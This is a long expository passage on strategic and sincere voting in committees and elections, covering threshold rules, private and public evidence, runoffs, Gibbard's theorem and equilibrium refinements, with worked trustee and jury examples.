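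The government might hope for a more convenient equilibrium. In *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) point out that in the sender's best equilibrium everyone votes for the sender's option whatever message they receive. None of the three members can defeat the ban alone, so none gains by switching, and even a ban that is unlikely to be beneficial always passes. Kerman et al. find this prediction unappealing because the messages play no part in it, so they look instead for messages after which sincere voting is an equilibrium.

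The cost to the sender depends on the size of the committee. Let p be the initial chance that the proposal is beneficial. The sender's best chances of success, up to a maximum of 1, are as follows:

- 2p with public messages;
- p(n + T + 1)/(T + 1) with private messages to voters who are sincere even when it is a mistake;
- p(n + T + 2)/(T + 2) with private messages that make sincere voting an equilibrium, if the rule is not unanimity.

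For p = 0.3 and simple majority, these formulas give the following results.

| Members | T | Public messages | Private messages, sincere voters | Private messages, sincere equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 9 | 4 | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| 101 | 50 | 60% | 89.4% | 88.3% |

In the committee of three, the sender loses the whole advantage of private messages. In a committee of 101, the loss is about one percentage point. Under unanimity, the loss is zero because public messages are already the sender's best choice.

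When the proposal is harmful, the sender makes sincere voting an equilibrium by persuading T + 2 members instead of T + 1. With the spare vote, no member is ever pivotal, so each member's sincere vote is a best reply only because it cannot change the outcome.

This equilibrium seems fragile. In the committee of five, four members receive favourable messages if the sender promotes a harmful proposal, and all five do if the proposal is beneficial. Suppose members occasionally press the wrong button. One error can make a favourably informed member pivotal when the proposal is harmful, but it takes two when the proposal is beneficial. If errors are rare, being pivotal is again evidence that the proposal is harmful, and she should vote no. This problem doesn't arise with public messages, because colleagues' errors then provide no information about the facts.

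### Large electorates

In a large electorate, one vote is very unlikely to decide the result, so almost any pattern of voting is close to a Nash equilibrium. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* therefore uses a stricter test, based on whether groups of voters could do better by acting together. In its model, some voters always want the proposal, some never do, and the rest want it only if the facts favour it. The *informed majority decision* is the result the vote would have if everyone knew the facts. The paper assumes that this result depends on the facts, so neither of the first two groups can decide the vote alone.

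A set of voting plans is an *ε-strong Bayes–Nash equilibrium* if no group can change its members' plans so that none of them loses and at least one gains more than ε. Voters assess these gains before they receive their signals. The paper allows a small ε because an equilibrium with ε = 0 does not always exist.

As long as the two fixed camps vote for their own sides, voting plans reach the informed majority decision with probability approaching 1 if and only if they are ε-strong equilibria with ε approaching 0. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to B and the vote reaches that decision with probability F, the plans are an ε-strong equilibrium with ε = 2B(B + 1)(1 − F), so ε approaches 0 as F approaches 1. Conversely, if the vote often reaches the wrong decision, the voters whose preference depends on the facts can gain by switching together to a better plan.

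The result applies to sincere voting because sincere voters in the fixed camps vote for their own sides. In large votes, sincere voting therefore reaches the informed majority decision only when it is also an approximate equilibrium of this kind.

An example from the paper shows why an ordinary Nash equilibrium would not be enough. Voters must accept or reject restrictions during an epidemic. Accepting is worth 5 if the risk is high and 1 if it is low, while rejecting is worth 0 if the risk is high and 2 if it is low. The two risk levels are equally likely, and each voter's signal is 80% accurate. After a "low" signal, accepting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and rejecting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Every sincere voter therefore accepts regardless of the signal, for an average payoff of 3. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can change the result alone. But under simple majority, all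 the voters in a large electorate would gain by switching together to following their signals, because they would almost always choose correctly and average nearly 3.5.

If a correct decision (accepting when the risk is high or rejecting when it is low) were worth 1 and a mistake were worth 0, sincere voters would follow their signals. They would then almost always reach the correct decision as long as the required share of votes was between 20% and 80%.

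The theorem describes what happens as the electorate grows without limit, so its conclusion may not hold for a committee of nine. It also holds for many voting plans besides sincere ones. It implies that if sincere voting regularly gives the wrong result in a large electorate, some group has a reason to abandon it.

### Sharing evidence before the vote

The most direct fix is to let voters share their signals before they decide. In a *straw vote*, members report their signals, the chair announces the totals, and the committee then holds the binding vote. Identical jurors have no reason to lie, since they all want the same verdict once they know the totals. If the three jurors under unanimity reported honestly, they would vote as if every signal were public.

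Members with different standards may prefer to mislead one another. Laslier and Weibull study a straw vote followed by a simple-majority decision. They find that honest reporting is compatible with equilibrium if and only if all members need the same number of "guilty" signals to favour conviction. In their example, the hawk needs only one "guilty" signal, while the other two members each need two. Her report can tip the verdict only when exactly one of the others saw "guilty". That signal is enough for her to want a conviction, so she reports "guilty" even if she saw "innocent".

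A straw vote also does not eliminate other equilibria. Even after honest reports, the members may all vote to acquit regardless of the totals, since no member can change that result alone.

*The Art of Two-Round Voting* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about large electorates. It considers signals biased towards one answer. For example, a voter might receive a "high risk" signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If 1,000 voters vote once, each following their signal, about 900 accept restrictions when the risk is high and about 600 when it is low, so a simple majority accepts them in both cases.

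The paper proves that, for a large class of such problems, one round of simple-majority voting has no equilibrium in which voters don't randomize and those with the same preferences use the same strategy. The remaining equilibria are hard to calculate, and similar voters have no way to know which of them should use which strategy.

With two rounds, voters can interpret the first tally and then vote sincerely in the second. If the two risk levels are equally likely at first and the two mistakes are equally bad, a first-round count of 600 is strong evidence of low risk, even though most voters favoured acceptance. The tally would have to exceed about 77% for high risk to be more likely than low risk.

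Two rounds work even when voters have different preferences, but the equilibrium is only approximate. In a large electorate, a single false report changes the result only if the tally falls almost exactly on the dividing line, so voters have very little incentive to lie. This is consistent with Laslier and Weibull, who require that no member gain anything from lying, a stricter test that is more relevant to a small committee.

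*The Art of Two-Round Voting* also proves that every approximate equilibrium of the two-round game, in the sense that allows for group deviations, reaches the informed majority decision with probability approaching 1 as ε approaches 0. The extra round gives voters a simple way to reach that decision, but they can still ignore the first round and play a complicated one-round equilibrium in the second.

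### Changing the incentives of a single voter

Other solutions leave the evidence private and give voters a reason to vote sincerely that does not depend on a close result. Laslier and Weibull propose a slightly randomised majority rule. With a small probability, the chair draws one ballot at random and follows it; otherwise, the chair follows the majority. A member whose ballot is drawn is in effect deciding alone, so she wants that ballot to be sincere.

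In the committee with the hawk, a 3.6% chance of a random draw is enough to make sincere voting an equilibrium. The required chance approaches zero as the committee grows, and a suitable choice makes sincere voting the only equilibrium.

The draw can be this rare because the hawk's incentive to depart from sincere voting was so weak. The three jurors under unanimity would need a much more frequent draw. After an "innocent" signal, a sincere vote leaves a juror 0.084 worse off under the ordinary rule, as calculated above. If the chair draws a ballot at random, it is hers with probability 1/3, and a sincere vote then leaves her 0.4 better off. The chance of a draw would have to be about 39% to make up for the loss. A random juror's opinion would then decide more than a third of cases, so the jury would hardly be using a unanimity rule.

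A small dislike of voting against one's own judgement can have the same effect. In a committee of three, the hawk votes sincerely if this dislike is about 0.002, on a scale where her loss from acquitting a guilty defendant is 2.05. In Laslier and Weibull's calculations for committees of 5 to 17 members, the required dislike rises to about 0.03, and it then falls towards zero as the committee grows. In a large committee, a vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that even a slight dislike of voting insincerely outweighs any strategic advantage. The jurors under unanimity would need a dislike of at least 0.084 times the value of a correct verdict.

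Laslier and Weibull suggest that concern for reputation could also supply this motive. The Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank publish their board members' votes, which outsiders can later compare with how the economy performed. A member who wants to look competent has a reason to vote for whatever her evidence supports. But this concern rewards votes that prove right, which may not be sincere. A juror who demands strong proof may sincerely want to acquit a defendant who is probably guilty, but concern for her record would push her to convict.

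*Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) uses the cost of a recount instead. Candidate R wins outright if R's vote share is above an upper limit, and L wins outright if it is below a lower limit. Between the limits there is a recount, which costs every voter something but always confirms the first count. A third cutoff between the limits determines who wins after the recount. A vote can therefore matter in three ways, by changing the winner at this cutoff or by causing or preventing a recount at either limit.

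Suppose 70% of voters receive the correct signal and follow it, and the limits are 40% and 60%. If R is the better candidate, R's expected share is 70%, so a result at the 60% limit is much more likely than a tie (about 10²⁸ times more likely with 1,000 other voters). A voter who has seen evidence for R therefore votes for R, mainly to help avoid a recount. Voters who have seen evidence for L have the same incentive to vote for L at the 40% limit.

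In a large election, the possibility of a costly recount can make following one's signal an equilibrium even when voters' preferences conflict, because everyone wants to avoid the cost. The chance of a recount approaches zero as the electorate grows. The initial probabilities must not be too extreme, and each lower limit works with at most one upper limit. Damiano and colleagues show that if the limits are slightly wrong, an equilibrium still exists in which the better-informed result prevails, but some voters ignore one of the two possible signals.

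Damiano and colleagues call this behaviour sincere voting, but under the definitions used here it is informative voting. Their model includes a minority who want the candidate who does not fit the facts. In the equilibrium, these voters also follow their signals, helping to elect the candidate they like less in order to avoid a recount. This incentive is extremely weak. In the example with 1,000 other voters, the chance that their votes land exactly on the 60% limit when R is better is about four in a trillion, so any small burden or pleasure from the vote itself would outweigh it.

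## Three or more outcomes: when a sincere voter gains by switching

When there is a third possible outcome, a sincere vote can be a mistake even if nobody holds private evidence. The museum trustee preferred the west wing but voted for the east wing because she knew how her colleagues would vote, and the east wing was one vote short. She had nothing to learn about the facts from their votes.

Suppose everyone's preferences and all evidence about the facts are public. Each voter ranks the options by expected payoff, with no ties. T + 1 is more than half of n, so at most one challenger can pass.

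### The one-vote-short condition

If a voter's colleagues already give some challenger more than T votes, that challenger wins however she votes. Otherwise, her vote for challenger x makes x win if exactly T colleagues also vote for x, and leaves the status quo in place if fewer do.

If everyone votes sincerely and some option receives more than T votes, the votes are an equilibrium. The people who voted for that option already have their favourite outcome, and nobody else can change it.

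If no option receives more than T votes, the outcome is the status quo. A voter can change this only by switching to a challenger that has exactly T votes, and she gains only if she prefers that challenger to the status quo. Sincere voting therefore fails to be an equilibrium exactly when no option passes and, for some challenger y,

N(y) = T, and at least one voter who chose another option prefers y to s.

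That voter's favourite must be a challenger other than y, because someone who likes the status quo best would not want y to pass. With only one challenger, no such voter exists, which agrees with the earlier result for two options.

More generally, a voter who prefers at most one challenger to the status quo never gains by voting insincerely. Her ballot can at most supply the last vote a challenger needs, and she wants to help no more than one challenger. So if each side in a dispute prefers the status quo to the other side's plan, no one gains by voting insincerely. Voters who would accept a compromise, however, may gain by doing so.

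The condition depends only on how voters rank the options, not on how strongly they feel. Public evidence can change these rankings. Suppose six trustees favour the east wing, three favour the west wing and six votes are needed (T = 5). The east wing passes, and sincere voting is an equilibrium. If a published soil survey then persuades one of the six to favour the west wing, the east wing has five votes, one too few to pass. Sincere voting is no longer an equilibrium if any west-wing supporter prefers the east wing to no wing, because that trustee would gain by switching.

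### Two challengers and an unpopular status quo

Myatt's 2007 paper studies the case in which every voter would accept a compromise. In this *qualified-majority game*, each voter must vote for one of two challengers, and the usual threshold rule decides the outcome. Every voter receives a payoff of 0 from the status quo and a positive payoff from either challenger, but voters disagree about which challenger is better. An earlier version, *Strategic Voting Under the Qualified Majority Rule* (Myatt 2000), notes that the model extends easily to abstention, since every voter prefers both challengers to the status quo.

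Sincere voting fails in this game if neither challenger passes and one of them has exactly T votes, because anyone who voted for the other challenger would rather switch than keep the status quo.

Myatt makes a similar statement about voters who each cast a fixed vote regardless of their preferences. Any vote totals can then occur in an equilibrium unless a challenger has exactly T votes. This condition differs from the one for sincere voting only when one challenger wins by a single vote under simple majority. Suppose A beats B by five votes to four, with T = 4. B has exactly T votes, so any of A's five voters who preferred B could elect B by switching. When the votes are sincere, none of the five prefers B, and the result is an equilibrium.

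### Nine trustees at every threshold

Suppose five of the nine trustees prefer the east wing (A), four prefer the west wing (B), and all nine rank having no wing last. Sincere voting always gives A five votes and B four, but the outcome depends on the threshold.

| T | Votes needed | Outcome | Can one voter gain by switching? | Is sincere voting an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | A | No | Yes |
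| 5 | 6 | Status quo | Yes, any B supporter | No |
| 6 | 7 | Status quo | No | Yes |
| 7 | 8 | Status quo | No | Yes |
| 8 | 9 | Status quo | No | Yes |

At T = 5, A is one vote short. Any B supporter who switches to A gets her second choice instead of her last. An A supporter cannot gain by switching, because one more vote would bring B only to five. Once a single B supporter has switched, A passes by six votes to three and nobody wants to change again. But the rules don't determine which of the four B supporters should switch, and if each leaves it to the others, the museum gets no wing.

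At T = 6, A needs two more votes. No single trustee can supply both, so sincere voting is an equilibrium again, as it is at T = 7 and T = 8. In all three cases, the sincere equilibrium leaves the museum with no wing, although all nine trustees prefer either wing to none.

B supporters could get A passed by switching together, which would take two of them at T = 6, three at T = 7 and all four at T = 8. Every trustee would then be better off. No group could gain this way when there was only one proposal. Nash equilibrium allows such group gains because it requires only that no voter can gain by switching alone. Some refinements also account for group switches or occasional mistakes, and may rule out these equilibria.

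A modeller who checks only whether sincere voting is an equilibrium will therefore accept T = 6 and reject T = 5. But the trustees are in a better position at T = 5, because one of them can correct the outcome alone by switching votes.

The five-to-four split is only one possibility. If every trustee ranks the status quo last and may prefer either wing, there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of preference, which divide as follows.

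| T | Equilibrium, and a wing passes | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium, but no wing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 260 | 252 | 0 |
| 6 | 92 | 168 | 252 |
| 7 | 20 | 72 | 420 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 492 |

Sincere voting fails most often at T = 5, one vote above simple majority. It fails less often as the threshold rises further, but mainly because both wings are too far from passing for one vote to change the outcome. Under unanimity, sincere voting is an equilibrium in 494 of the 512 patterns and leaves the museum without a wing in all but two of those.

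Raising T helped voters in the earlier case, where an interested politician controlled the evidence about one proposal. But when there are two proposals that everyone likes, a high threshold can keep both from passing if voters disagree about which is better.

### A large election as a threshold game

A plurality election can have the same structure. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt 2004) fixes the number of votes for a disliked candidate and treats it as the threshold that one of two challengers must exceed. The voters in the game are the people who want the disliked candidate to lose.

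Myatt's example is the 1970 Senate election in New York. James Buckley, a conservative, won with 2,288,190 votes. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 2,171,232 and 1,434,472. Together the liberals had 3,605,704 votes, or 61% of the total, but one of them needed more than about 63.5% of those votes to beat Buckley.

Ottinger was 116,959 votes short of winning, about 8% of Goodell's vote. No single Goodell voter could have closed that gap, so the result passes the same test as the trustees' votes at T = 6. The result was still bad for every liberal voter who liked Buckley least. The totals don't show how many liberals voted sincerely, and Myatt allows that some Goodell supporters may already have switched to Ottinger.

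One response is to assume that voters think as members of a group, as in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (Bouton and Ogden, 2017). Each voter follows the rule that would be best for people with the same preferences if all of them followed it. In the model, a majority prefers both A and B to C but is split over which of the two is best. Turnout in each group is uncertain, so C might or might not win if the majority divides its votes.

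Sincere voting is then more likely to be an equilibrium if the majority is evenly divided and C's supporters are few. It is also more likely if majority voters care a lot about whether A or B wins and little about whether their second choice beats C. Strength of preference matters here because a group has to weigh the chance of electing its favourite against the risk of electing C, while an individual who knows exactly how everyone else will vote has no such risk to weigh.

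In this model, sincere voting and voting in which the whole majority backs one candidate are never both equilibria. The nine trustees would face a similar choice if they voted as two blocs. At every threshold from T = 5 to T = 8, either bloc could get a wing built by joining the other, so splitting their votes would not be an equilibrium. Each bloc would still prefer the other to be the one that switches.

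### Why the dominance proof no longer works

A sincere vote can be worse than the alternative when there are two challengers, though with one proposal it never was, whatever the others did. In one example, T = 5 and a trustee prefers A, then B, then no wing. Her eight colleagues each vote for A or B, which they can do in 256 ways.

| Colleagues' votes | Number of ways | Outcome if she votes A | Outcome if she votes B |
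|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 for A | 37 | A | A |
| 5 for A, 3 for B | 56 | A | Status quo |
| 4 for A, 4 for B | 70 | Status quo | Status quo |
| 3 for A, 5 for B | 56 | Status quo | B |
| At least 6 for B | 37 | B | B |

If five of her colleagues vote for B, she should vote for B too, because her sincere vote would leave the museum without a wing. If five vote for A, she should vote for A. Neither ballot dominates the other, so her best vote depends on how she expects her colleagues to vote.

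Let u(A) and u(B) be what she gains from each wing compared with no wing. Let q(A) be the probability that exactly T colleagues vote for A, and q(B) the same for B. At T = 5, as at any higher threshold, both cannot happen at once. Myatt shows that she should vote for A if

q(A) × u(A) > q(B) × u(B).

Unlike with a single proposal, there are two products to compare, so a change in the probabilities can reverse the answer.

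Suppose a voter values A at 3 and B at 2, and thinks each colleague will independently vote for B with probability p. At T = 5, q(B)/q(A) is (p/(1 − p))². She should vote for B when this ratio exceeds 3/2, which happens once p is above about 55%. Under unanimity the exponent is 8, and she should switch once p is above about 51%. A higher threshold makes her more sensitive to a small lead because her vote is then much less likely to be decisive for the trailing wing than for the leading one.

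Her problem disappears only at T = 4, and only if the committee has an odd number of members and nobody votes for the status quo. One wing must then pass, so there are only two possible outcomes and a sincere vote is again never worse. If eight trustees split four to four, both wings would be one vote short of a majority, and any trustee could gain by switching.

### Gibbard's theorem

No change to the ballot can restore the dominance proof in general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for every voting procedure that does not involve chance. A *game form* specifies the choices open to each player and the outcome of each combination of choices, but not the players' preferences. Gibbard showed that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, then one player is a dictator.

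A dominant strategy here is one that is never worse than any other, whatever the other players do. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the proof, Vlek defines a dictator as a player who can force any possible outcome, whatever the others do. No trustee can do this, and the rule at T = 5 allows three outcomes, so the theorem implies that at least one trustee lacks a dominant strategy under some preferences. The last example describes such a trustee.

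The trustees could avoid the problem by voting on only two outcomes or by using chance, for example by having the chair follow one ballot drawn at random. Ranking the wings or scoring them out of ten would not avoid it, because the theorem covers any kind of ballot.

The theorem does not rule out sincere voting as an equilibrium when there are three options. A dominant strategy must be a best reply to everything the others might do, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only a best reply to what they actually do. At T = 5, none of the nine trustees has a dominant strategy under any of the 512 patterns of preference counted above, but sincere voting is an equilibrium in 260 of those patterns.

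The theorem also assumes that a procedure must work for all possible preferences. If the modeller knows that every voter prefers at most one challenger to the status quo, then voting sincerely is a dominant strategy for each voter under a threshold rule.

### Thresholds below one half

If T + 1 is no more than half of n, two challengers can both pass the threshold, so the game needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose the one with more votes wins and a coin toss settles ties. Then a challenger passing the threshold under sincere voting no longer guarantees that sincere voting is an equilibrium.

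For example, suppose nine voters choose among three challengers with T = 3. Four like C best, three like A best and two like B best, and the supporters of A and B all like C least. If everyone votes sincerely, only C passes, with four votes. If one B supporter switches to A, then A also has four votes and wins half the time. That voter gains by switching, even though C had already exceeded T.

Many public elections use a runoff instead. The candidate with the most first-round votes wins outright if their share exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the top two candidates meet in a second round. Bouton (2012), in *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections*, notes that thresholds below 50% are fairly common. Costa Rica and New York City use 40%. In Argentina, a candidate needs 45%, or 40% with a ten-point lead, to win in the first round.

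In a runoff system, if no candidate passes the threshold, there is another vote instead of a fixed status quo, so a first-round ballot can affect the result in more ways. It can give a candidate an outright win or prevent one, and it can change who reaches the second round. If the threshold is below 50%, it can also decide which of two candidates wins when both pass.

Bouton's main model again has a majority that prefers both A and B to C but disagrees about which is better. C's supporters are a minority and don't care which of the other two wins. Turnout varies, so every voter has some chance of being pivotal. Different people vote in the second round, so C has a small chance of winning it.

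With a threshold of 50%, sincere voting is an equilibrium if the expected first-round shares are 30% for A, 26% for B and 44% for C. A vote from the majority is then most likely to affect the result by deciding whether A or B faces C in the second round, so each voter backs their favourite.

If the shares are 38%, 18% and 44%, sincere voting is not an equilibrium. B's supporters do better to vote for A, because B is now so far behind that a vote for B is less likely to get B into the second round than a vote for A is to save the majority from an upset there by giving A an outright win. This example needs a very large electorate, because as the number of voters grows, the two probabilities shrink at almost the same rate. By Bouton's figures, the exponents are about −0.0364 and −0.0369 per expected voter.

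The result also depends on some difference between the rounds. If the same people voted twice, any voter who could give A an outright victory would know that A would beat C in the second round anyway. B's supporters would then lose nothing by staying with B. Bouton shows that the incentive to switch returns if the electorate partly changes between rounds, or if voters believe a second round is costly.

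### A sincere equilibrium that elects the least popular candidate

With a threshold below 50%, sincere voting can be an equilibrium even when it elects a candidate who would lose to either rival head-to-head. Bouton gives an example with a 40% threshold and expected shares of 30% for A, 29% for B and 41% for C. C wins outright, although 59% of voters prefer both A and B to C.

This differs from the trustees' failure at T = 6, where a sincere vote was a best reply only because it made no difference. In Bouton's model every vote might matter, and members of the majority still have a positive reason to vote sincerely. Since the threshold is a share of all votes cast, votes for A and B lower C's share equally. If C falls below 40%, there is a second round, which C will almost certainly lose. A voter who prefers B can therefore help to stop C and help B into the second round with the same ballot.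 Only a large group of voters all switching to one candidate could do better.

If the candidate with the most votes always won, B's supporters could stop C only by making A or B finish first, so they would have reason to vote for whichever was stronger. Governments sometimes choose a threshold of around 40% as a compromise between that rule and a 50% runoff. Bouton's result suggests that this compromise can be more likely to elect a minority candidate than a system with no second round.

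Bouton calls this the *Ortega effect*, after Daniel Ortega, who won Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election. A candidate there could win outright with 40% of the vote, or with 35% and a lead of five percentage points. Polls indicated that Ortega would win in the first round because the right was divided. Right-wing voters stayed divided anyway, giving 28.3% to Eduardo Montealegre and 27.1% to José Rizo, and Ortega won with 38%. The model shows that strategic voters could have behaved this way. But people who never thought about strategy would have produced the same totals, so the election illustrates the effect but is a weak test of it.

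### Runoffs with a fuller range of preferences

Bouton's sincere equilibrium at the 50% threshold depends on C's supporters being indifferent between A and B. In *Majority runoff elections*, Bouton and Gratton (2015) allow every ranking of the three candidates and every strength of preference. They look for equilibria that survive any kind of small mistake by voters, and find that sincere voting by everyone is never one of them.

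The different ways a vote can be pivotal suggest why. If a vote is most likely to matter by deciding who comes second, some of the leader's supporters gain by voting for the opponent they want the leader to face in the second round. If it is most likely to matter by deciding whether the leader wins outright, some of the third candidate's supporters gain by voting for the leader, to avoid a second round that their least preferred candidate might win. When the electorate includes voters with every ranking of the candidates, one group or the other always has a reason to switch.

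The second round also does not guarantee that the most widely acceptable candidate wins. Bouton and Gratton find equilibria in which all three candidates receive votes, but the one who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest comes third and drops out. They point to Peru's 2006 presidential election. Polls suggested that Lourdes Flores Nano would have beaten either of the other serious candidates in a second round, but she did not reach it.

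Runoffs may still encourage sincere voting more than a single round does. In Bouton and Ogden's model of group-minded voters, whenever sincere voting is an equilibrium in a single round, it is the only equilibrium under a 50% runoff. But people may not respond to the difference. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants coordinated on one candidate about as much under runoff rules as in a single round, even when sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff.

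## The many other equilibria and the rules for excluding them

Proving that sincere voting is an equilibrium does not show that people will vote sincerely, because the same game usually has many other equilibria, some with outcomes that nobody wants. *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, by Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues, gives a minimal example in which three voters choose between a and b by majority, and all three prefer a. If all three vote for b, no one can gain by switching alone, because b would still win two to one. Three votes for b are therefore a Nash equilibrium, just as three votes for a are.

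Dhillon and Lockwood (1999), in *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, trace the problem to the fact that voters in a Nash equilibrium can hold any expectations about the other voters that turn out to be correct. Here each voter correctly expects the other two to vote for b.

Game theorists exclude such cases by adding a requirement, called a *refinement*. When one proposal faces the status quo, most refinements select only sincere voting. When there are three possible outcomes, refinements give different results, and some exclude sincere voting.

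### Counting the equilibria

Suppose Y voters support a single proposal, N oppose it, and nobody is indifferent, so that n = Y + N. Let k be the number of yes votes. Whether the votes are an equilibrium depends on k as follows.

- If k is T − 1 or less, the proposal fails by at least two votes. No single voter can change that, so any such set of votes is an equilibrium.
- If k is T + 2 or more, the proposal passes with at least one vote to spare, and again any such set of votes is an equilibrium.
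- If k is T + 1, each yes voter could defeat the proposal. The votes are an equilibrium only if all T + 1 of these voters support it.
- If k is T, each no voter could pass the proposal. The votes are an equilibrium only if all n − T of these voters oppose it.

Write C(m, j) for the number of ways to choose j people from m, which is zero if j is larger than m. If voters do not randomise, the number of equilibria is

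Suppose n voters each vote yes or no on a proposal, which passes if more than T vote yes. Y of them want it to pass and the other N want it to fail. The number of pure-strategy Nash equilibria is then Σ C(n, k) for k ≤ T − 1, plus Σ C(n, k) for k ≥ T + 2, plus C(Y, T + 1) + C(N, n − T). The two sums count the vote profiles with k yes votes in which no single voter can change the outcome, so all of these are equilibria. The last two terms count the profiles in which some voters could change the outcome by switching their votes, but all of those voters prefer the current outcome.

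For three supporters and T = 1, this gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5 of the 8 possible sets of votes. For five supporters and T = 2, it gives 6 + 6 + 10 + 0 = 22 of 32. In six of those 22, the committee rejects a proposal that all five members want.

In *A concept of sincerity for combinatorial voting*, De Sinopoli and Meroni call it a basic problem of voting theory that any set of votes is an equilibrium if no voter could change the outcome alone. The problem gets worse as the number of voters grows. If 101 voters all support a proposal and decide by simple majority, about 92% of the possible sets of votes are equilibria, and the proposal fails in nearly half of those.

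Two museum committees show how much each refinement excludes. In one committee, six trustees want a new wing, three oppose it, and approval takes six votes (T = 5). The formula gives 256 + 46 + 1 + 0 = 303 equilibria out of 512 sets of votes. The wing passes if everyone votes sincerely, but it fails in 256 of the 303 equilibria.

The other committee, from the previous section, must choose between wings A and B, and a wing needs seven votes to pass (T = 6). Five trustees prefer A, four prefer B, all nine rank having no wing last, and each must vote for one of the wings. By Myatt's condition, a set of votes is an equilibrium unless one wing has exactly six votes. This excludes 168 of the 512 possible sets and leaves 344 equilibria. A passes in 46 of them, B passes in 46, and neither passes in 252, including the sincere equilibrium.

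The table applies each refinement separately to the two committees.

| Refinement | One proposal: equilibria left | Of these, wing fails | Two wings: equilibria left | Of these, no wing passes | Two wings: is sincere voting among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 256 | 344 | 252 | Yes |
| Nobody casts a weakly dominated vote | 1 | 0 | 344 | 252 | Yes |
| Repeated elimination of dominated votes | 1 | 0 | 344 | 252 | Yes |
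| Each vote has the same tiny chance of going to the wrong option | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Each vote has the same tiny chance of getting lost | 257 | 256 | 254 | 252 | Yes |
| No group can gain by switching together | 8 | 0 | 86 | 0 | No |
| Truth bias | 1 | 0 | 17 | 1 | Yes |

### Excluding weakly dominated votes

When there is one proposal and nobody is indifferent, every insincere vote is weakly dominated, as proved earlier. If nobody casts such a vote, the sincere equilibrium is the only one of the 303 that remains. *Multiple Equilibria in the Citizen-Candidate Model of Representative Democracy* (Dhillon and Lockwood, 2002) relies on the same fact for elections with two candidates.

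The refinement needs a small adjustment in models with a continuum of voters, where a single vote never changes the result and so no vote is dominated. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) uses such a model and instead assumes that each voter chooses between two options as if her ballot decided the winner. In a finite committee voting on one proposal, this assumption leads to the same ballots as excluding dominated votes.

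With two wings, neither ballot dominates the other, as the previous section showed, so the refinement excludes none of the 344 equilibria. If the trustees could also vote for having no wing, the refinement would exclude that ballot but still none of the 344 equilibria.

Excluding dominated votes is nearly as weak a rule in plurality elections, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Dhillon and Lockwood's 1999 paper shows that with more than three voters and strict preferences, the only dominated vote is for the voter's least preferred candidate. *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (Messner and Polborn, 2005) shows how little this rule excludes in an example with eleven voters.

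| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | A | B |

A majority likes C best, and C wins if everyone votes sincerely. But it is also an equilibrium for all eleven voters to vote for A, and none of them would be voting for their worst candidate.

A plurality election still has an equilibrium when dominated votes are excluded. If there are at least three voters and none is indifferent between any candidates, having everyone vote for their preferred candidate from any fixed pair is an equilibrium without dominated votes. Duggan and Sekiya (2008), in *Voting Equilibria in Multi-candidate Elections*, point out that this construction can fail if voters rank some candidates equally. They give an example with six voters and four candidates in which, for every pair of candidates, some voter ranks both last.

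Duggan and Sekiya instead start from sincere votes. If a voter can gain by switching, she switches to her favorite among the candidates her vote would put in first place or in a tie for first. They prove that repeating this voter by voter always leads to an equilibrium in which no one casts a dominated vote. In their example, this takes two switches.

In a threshold game without indifference, the procedure needs at most one switch to reach an equilibrium. If sincere voting is not an equilibrium, some challenger has exactly T votes and a voter gains by giving it one more, which makes it pass. If two challengers each have T votes, she chooses the one she prefers. The new votes form an equilibrium because the challenger's original supporters have their favourite outcome, the voter who switched cannot do better, and nobody else can change the result. In the committee that is divided five to four,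 A is built after one switch at T = 5. At T = 6 sincere voting is already an equilibrium, so nobody switches and the museum gets no wing.

### Repeating the elimination

A voter who knows that her colleagues will not cast dominated votes can ignore the cases in which they do. Some of her own votes may then become dominated, and her colleagues can rule those out in turn. Farquharson called the result of repeating this reasoning "sophisticated voting". Moulin (1979), in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*, generalised the idea to procedures in which the repeated elimination of dominated strategies settles the outcome. These include voting by veto and voting through a series of two-way choices.

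For plurality elections with three candidates, Dhillon and Lockwood found that the elimination determines the outcome if more than two-thirds of the voters agree on which candidate is worst. Suppose seven of nine voters rank C last. After one round of elimination, C can receive at most two votes. At least seven votes go to A or B, so one of them has at least four and C cannot win. In the second round, C's two supporters realise that a vote for C is wasted, so all nine voters choose sincerely between A and B.

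If only six of the nine ranked C last, C could still receive three votes and tie with the other two candidates. Whether the elimination went further would then depend on how the voters compared their second choice with a three-way tie. Dhillon and Lockwood prove that the elimination always stops after one round once agreement falls somewhat below two-thirds, and that the range between that level and two-thirds shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows. Even when elimination settles the outcome, a small electorate may not elect the candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way contest.

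A similar condition applies to threshold games. In the committee choosing between two wings at T = 6, no ballot is dominated, so the elimination never starts. If three of A's five supporters would instead rather have no wing than B, sincere voting still gives five votes to A and four to B, so neither wing passes, and sincere voting remains an equilibrium.

For those three trustees, a vote for B is now dominated. B needs seven votes, so the other six trustees cannot pass it alone. Once those six realise that B cannot pass, they do better to vote for A, and A passes unanimously. The elimination excludes the sincere equilibrium and leads to an outcome that every trustee prefers to the sincere one. In general, a challenger drops out in this way if at least n − T voters like it less than the status quo.

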